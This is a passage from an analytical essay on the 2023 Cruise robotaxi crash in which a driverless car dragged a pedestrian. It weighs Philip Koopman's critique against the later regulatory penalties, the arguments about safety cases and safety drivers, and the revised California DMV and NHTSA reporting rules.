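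The investigation also says little about the role of General Motors, which was Quinn Emanuel's client along with Cruise. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points out that the lawyers quote Cruise's internal discussions at length but describe none of GM's. He notes that GM appears mainly as the company that urged Cruise to include the dragging in the 30-day report. Readers cannot tell when GM learned about the dragging or what it advised before then. Smith also argues that Cruise misled the public and at some point did so intentionally. The record of the 6:45 a.m. meeting supports him, because Cruise's leaders already knew about the dragging when they decided not to change the public statement.

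### The penalties

Koopman's paper does not cover the penalties, which took until November 2024 to settle. The CPUC's case ended first. The commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) ordered Cruise to answer accusations that it had given incomplete information and made misleading public comments. The comments were in a 24 October blog post, where Vogt wrote that Cruise had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, including the full video. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. A CPUC judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, which was $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had left the commission without the full details.

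Cruise raised its offer to that amount, the maximum penalty according to Claims Journal (2024), and promised to share more collision reports. The commission approved the settlement on 20 June 2024, according to *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash* (Chiem, 2024). The judge had postponed the hearing on the original accusations to consider a settlement, so the conflict between Alvarado and the analyst stayed unresolved.

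In September 2024, Cruise agreed under NHTSA's *Consent Order* to pay $1.5 million and to report regularly on its software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks for at least two years. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed both reports that omitted it. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries, to add details about what its automated driving system had done. This strengthens Koopman's criticism, because the October reports were not the only incomplete ones. The amendments also fit an explanation a Cruise lawyer drafted for employees in October 2023, in which he called simply notifying NHTSA of a crash "our usual practice".

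The Justice Department's case bears most directly on intent. In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine, a safety compliance program and annual reports, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years.

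This admission goes further than Quinn Emanuel's lawyers did, and an unsupervised paralegal no longer seems enough to explain the 1-day report. It does not prove a wider conspiracy, because Cruise made it in a deal that avoided a trial, the charge covers trying to influence an investigation as well as obstructing one, and the announcement does not identify who had the intent. Prosecutors also accepted that technical difficulties had kept NHTSA from seeing the dragging in the meeting.

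Prosecutors were lenient partly because Cruise had investigated itself thoroughly and published the findings. Cruise therefore benefited from an investigation that Koopman advises people to read skeptically.

The three penalties total about $2.1 million. The injured woman was to receive a settlement of $8 million to $12 million, according to press reports that Koopman cites in his magazine article.

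## What Koopman concludes about proving safety and keeping regulators' trust

None of the three penalties depended on whether Cruise had good reason to believe its cars were safe. Koopman cares more about that question than about the fines, but his paper does not analyze a safety case or reconstruct how Cruise concluded that they were. He makes narrower criticisms of Cruise's staff for dismissing dangers and of the decision to take the human out of the car.

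### A danger without a broken part

No part had failed, so Koopman uses the term "functional insufficiency" from ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles. Cruise's software correctly applied its rule for side impacts, but it had got the location of the impact wrong. To find that weakness beforehand, an engineer would have needed to ask what the car would do if it was wrong about where it had hit someone.

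Engineers routinely ask such questions through hazard analysis. They list the ways a system could hurt people, judge how severe and likely each is, and keep each on the list until they have removed it, reduced it or accepted it for stated reasons. Cruise's staff used a looser test. Besides the "insane hypothetical" remark, Koopman quotes a comment that nobody could reasonably expect the pedestrian to "flip over the adjacent car and wind up in our lane". He answers that such statements do not change the fact that it happened and will not prevent similar crashes.

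The staff had a point about the exact sequence, because no developer can foresee or test every scenario. But a hazard analysis can start from the harm without specifying the events that lead to it. A person can end up under a car after tripping at the curb, falling off a scooter or being thrown there by another vehicle, and in each case the car must not drive off.

In his magazine article, Koopman extends this reasoning to the seconds before the impact. His best reply to the objection about unforeseeable events is that a car should slow down when a nearby collision looks likely, because slowing down does not depend on a correct forecast. But a car that reacts to more possible dangers will also brake unnecessarily more often. Koopman mentions this problem of "phantom braking" but does not say how much of it he would accept.

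### What a safety case would have had to show

A company following the UL 4600 standard might claim that its car does not move after a collision while a person may be under it. Koopman does not work through this example, but it follows closely from his rule about movement after a collision. To justify the claim, the company would need to support several smaller ones.

| Smaller claim | Evidence needed | What happened on 2 October |
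|---|---|---|
| The car knows it may have hit a person | Tests with people standing, falling and lying down, some partly hidden | The software treated the unidentified object as a possible person |
| The car locates that person or recognizes that it can't | Tests of what the sensors miss near and under the car | The software recorded a side impact and did not register any doubt |
| The car stays still while the location is in doubt | A design rule, tested with deliberately wrong impact and map data | The car moved again after 0.05 seconds |
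| A human checks before the car moves | Timed trials with remote staff | The staff connected after the car had started moving |
| The car notices if it is dragging someone | Trials with dummies under the car | It stopped because it diagnosed a wheel fault |

The first smaller claim held up, so better recognition of pedestrians would have strengthened the part of the argument that least needed it. The third was false before the car went on the road, because Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some side impacts even when the object might be a person. A reviewer could have found this from the design alone.

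A safety case might not have changed the design. Companies write their own, and Cruise could have argued that pulling over protects people from being hit by other traffic, which is often true. A safety case helps only if someone competent looks for cases where it isn't and has the power to insist that the design address them. The public does not know what Cruise argued internally, because the commissioned reports did not cover it.

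A safety case would have been more useful on 3 October, when Cruise's leaders weighed the crash against the cars' overall record and decided to keep the fleet running. If it had included a written claim about people under the car, they would have known that the claim was false and that every car in the fleet relied on it.

### The argument from the overall record

Cruise's best defense was still its overall record, since the company said this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If driverless cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do, suspending them after one terrible crash could lead to more injuries. A standard that allows no unforeseen failures would keep every car off the road, including the safer ones.

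But five million miles is too few to establish such a record. If one event occurs in that distance, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million, approximately. Deaths are even less informative because American traffic kills only slightly more than one person per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as average traffic would have about a 94 percent chance of driving five million miles without killing anyone. The claim of a first injury is also hard to reconcile with NHTSA's later review, which counted three pedestrian collisions with injuries, although some of those may have involved cars with safety drivers or happened later.

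Koopman replies that infrequent crashes account for much of the harm on public roads, so being rare does not make a crash acceptable when the harm is severe. A risk that looked negligible for a few hundred cars would also have led to regular crashes as Cruise grew. At the rates Cruise estimated in its recall report, a fleet that drove 270 million miles with the same software would have about 3 to 27 similar crashes.

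Koopman writes in his conclusion that another major crash is inevitable and that one crash should not by itself end the development of the technology. A good average safety record may justify running a fleet, but it is a poor reason to leave a known, fixable defect in place.

### Removing the safety driver

Koopman concludes that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. He treats the cars' repeated interference with emergency crews as a warning Cruise should have heeded, and he suspects the company removed the drivers early for business and publicity reasons. That suspicion is plausible, but he cites no evidence for it from inside the company.

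His practical argument is stronger. A safety driver would have had almost two seconds between the impact and the second movement to take over and hold the brake, and even a driver who reacted slowly could have cut the dragging short. This would not have required unusual vigilance, because the impact would have alerted the driver. Koopman's other suggestion, that a driver would have slowed the car before it hit the woman, is less certain because attention drifts when a car usually drives itself well. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its safety driver had been looking at a phone.

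A driverless service has to remove the driver at some point, and it is hard to decide what evidence is enough to do so. California now requires a company to test ordinary-sized cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy them commercially, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Cruise had driven a hundred times the driverless minimum when its car dragged the woman. A mileage rule can screen out inexperienced companies, but it would not have exposed the flaw in Cruise's design.

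### Whether poor disclosure shut Cruise down

Koopman's best-known conclusion is that the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was arguably "the main reason Cruise operations eventually had to be shut down". In the magazine article, he suggests that the DMV suspended Cruise more because it felt duped than because of what the car had done. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers similarly called the suspension the result of a "self-inflicted wound".

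The DMV's stated grounds support this only in part. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), dated 24 October, gave two separate legal grounds for suspending the permit under which Cruise carried passengers. The first was unsafe performance. The car had moved with a pedestrian underneath, and the agency took this as a sign that Cruise's fleet might not react safely in a crash involving a pedestrian. The second was misrepresentation, because Cruise had not told officials about the pullover maneuver. California's rules allowed an immediate suspension on either ground. In a separate *Order of Suspension* for Cruise's driverless testing permit, the DMV again cited the failure to disclose and called it an unreasonable risk to the public.

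Cruise could therefore have lost its permit even if it had been candid, though there is some reason to doubt that it would have. After the collision with the fire truck in August, the DMV had limited the size of the fleet and let Cruise keep operating, and Cruise had a software fix within a month of the October crash. If Cruise had been candid, the DMV might have required only a smaller fleet or a temporary return to safety drivers. This is a guess, since dragging a person is much worse than anything the DMV had dealt with in August.

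The two grounds are also hard to separate. The DMV wrote that Cruise's omission had made it harder for the agency to evaluate whether the cars were safe. The agency had received the full video only on 13 October, eleven days before the suspension. A regulator that depends on a company for evidence has little basis for accepting the company's claim to have fixed a problem.

Koopman's explanation better fits what Cruise did next. The California DMV's suspension applied only in California and still allowed Cruise to test with safety drivers (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise then voluntarily grounded its driverless cars everywhere, which Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* as an attempt to "earn public trust".

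Koopman's claim is weakest as an explanation for the end of the business. When GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, it cited the time and money needed to expand the service and an increasingly competitive market. A company has reasons not to blame its own scandal, and the months that Cruise spent off the road surely made catching up more expensive. Even so, the closure came more than a year after the suspension, and GM could have made the same decision if Cruise had kept regulators' trust but was still losing money. Koopman published his paper before the closure, so his claim is best read as an explanation of the 2023 shutdown, and it is a plausible one if he gives the unsafe maneuver more weight.

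Koopman concludes more broadly that the car industry should give up its default tactic of telling regulators only what they explicitly ask for. That advice does not depend on whether secrecy destroyed Cruise, because either way, for ten days the DMV was responsible for judging cars whose most dangerous known behavior it had not seen.

### What regulators require now

California has moved closest to Koopman on safety cases. Since April 2026, companies have had to describe a safety case to get a permit. A January draft of the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines it as a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The last phrase describes what the dragging did to the pedestrian. Companies must also cover the safety of the intended function, which is the subject of the ISO standard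 that Koopman cites on functional insufficiency.

According to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a safety case must address 14 areas. Commenters objected that the DMV was asking for more than UL 4600's definition of a safety case, but the agency rejected the complaint. The CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxi companies did not change.

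The review may still be shallow. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies must describe how their evidence supports the safety case but need not submit all of that evidence. They can also choose which standards to follow. The DMV may consult outside experts, but they would need a fairly detailed description to notice a flaw like the one in Cruise's pullover rule.

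The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* does not include Koopman's rule that a car should stay still after hitting a person. For system failures, it still requires companies to explain how a car will stop safely, including by moving away from active traffic lanes where practicable. The January draft of the testing rules no longer describes the Minimal Risk Condition as "low-risk" and now defines it as a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. That is more accurate, but it still leaves out the risk to someone under the car.

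The deployment rules also widen what the DMV can demand after a crash. Companies must give it their full federal crash reports, and it can ask for video and technical data. But for supplementary crash data, the rules specify the 30 seconds before a collision, and the required data recorder has to keep only that period, whereas the 2023 dragging happened after the collision. The list of data is not exhaustive, and the DMV has other powers to request any visual evidence of an incident. It could therefore obtain footage from after a collision if the company had kept it, but it would have to know to ask, which was the problem in 2023.

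Misleading the DMV has become riskier for a company, at least on paper. The agency can now suspend a permit, after 30 days' notice, for misleading information in any submission, and it can still suspend one immediately for misrepresentation about safety. But it has replaced the safety ground it used against Cruise with one that requires an "imminent hazard" for immediate suspension, which the January draft defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can finish. A risk as low as the one Cruise estimated in its recall report might not meet that test. If the same thing happened today, the DMV might have to rely more on the company's lack of candor to suspend its permit immediately, which would bring the agency's legal case closer to Koopman's account of the Cruise case.

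Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, companies now have five days to report a crash in which a vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user. The order removed the one-day deadline and the separate ten-day report (Mayer Brown, 2025). Cruise had filed both the one-day and ten-day reports without mentioning the dragging. Companies must update a report by the middle of the following month if they learn something materially new.

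More time to file might help a company that is still working out what happened, but it would have made little difference to Cruise, whose staff knew about the dragging before they filed the first report. The threat of penalties matters more, and NHTSA can seek up to about $139 million for a related series of violations, compared with the $1.5 million Cruise paid. Public disclosure is weaker because a company may ask NHTSA to keep parts of its written narrative confidential, and readers would expect to find a second movement of the car in that narrative. Both agencies have mostly expanded or rearranged what companies must report when asked, while Koopman wants companies to volunteer what regulators do not know to ask about.

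### The industry after Cruise

Koopman warned that the wrong crash, handled badly, could threaten a company's existence and perhaps the whole industry's. The industry has survived, although Cruise has not. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Waymo did the analysis itself and has an interest in the result. But the analysis covers more than fifty times the distance Cruise had driven, so it is much better evidence than Cruise's data that a robotaxi can be safer than a human driver on average.

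That weakens any general case against operating without safety drivers, but it does less to answer Koopman's concern about rare, severe failures. At the national average, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a confident comparison of fatal crashes. A low injury rate also cannot show how a car will behave with someone trapped underneath it. Koopman ended his magazine article by asking every robotaxi company to explain publicly how it was addressing the lessons of the Cruise crash. After a crash of its own, Zoox came close to doing so in its 2025 recall notice.
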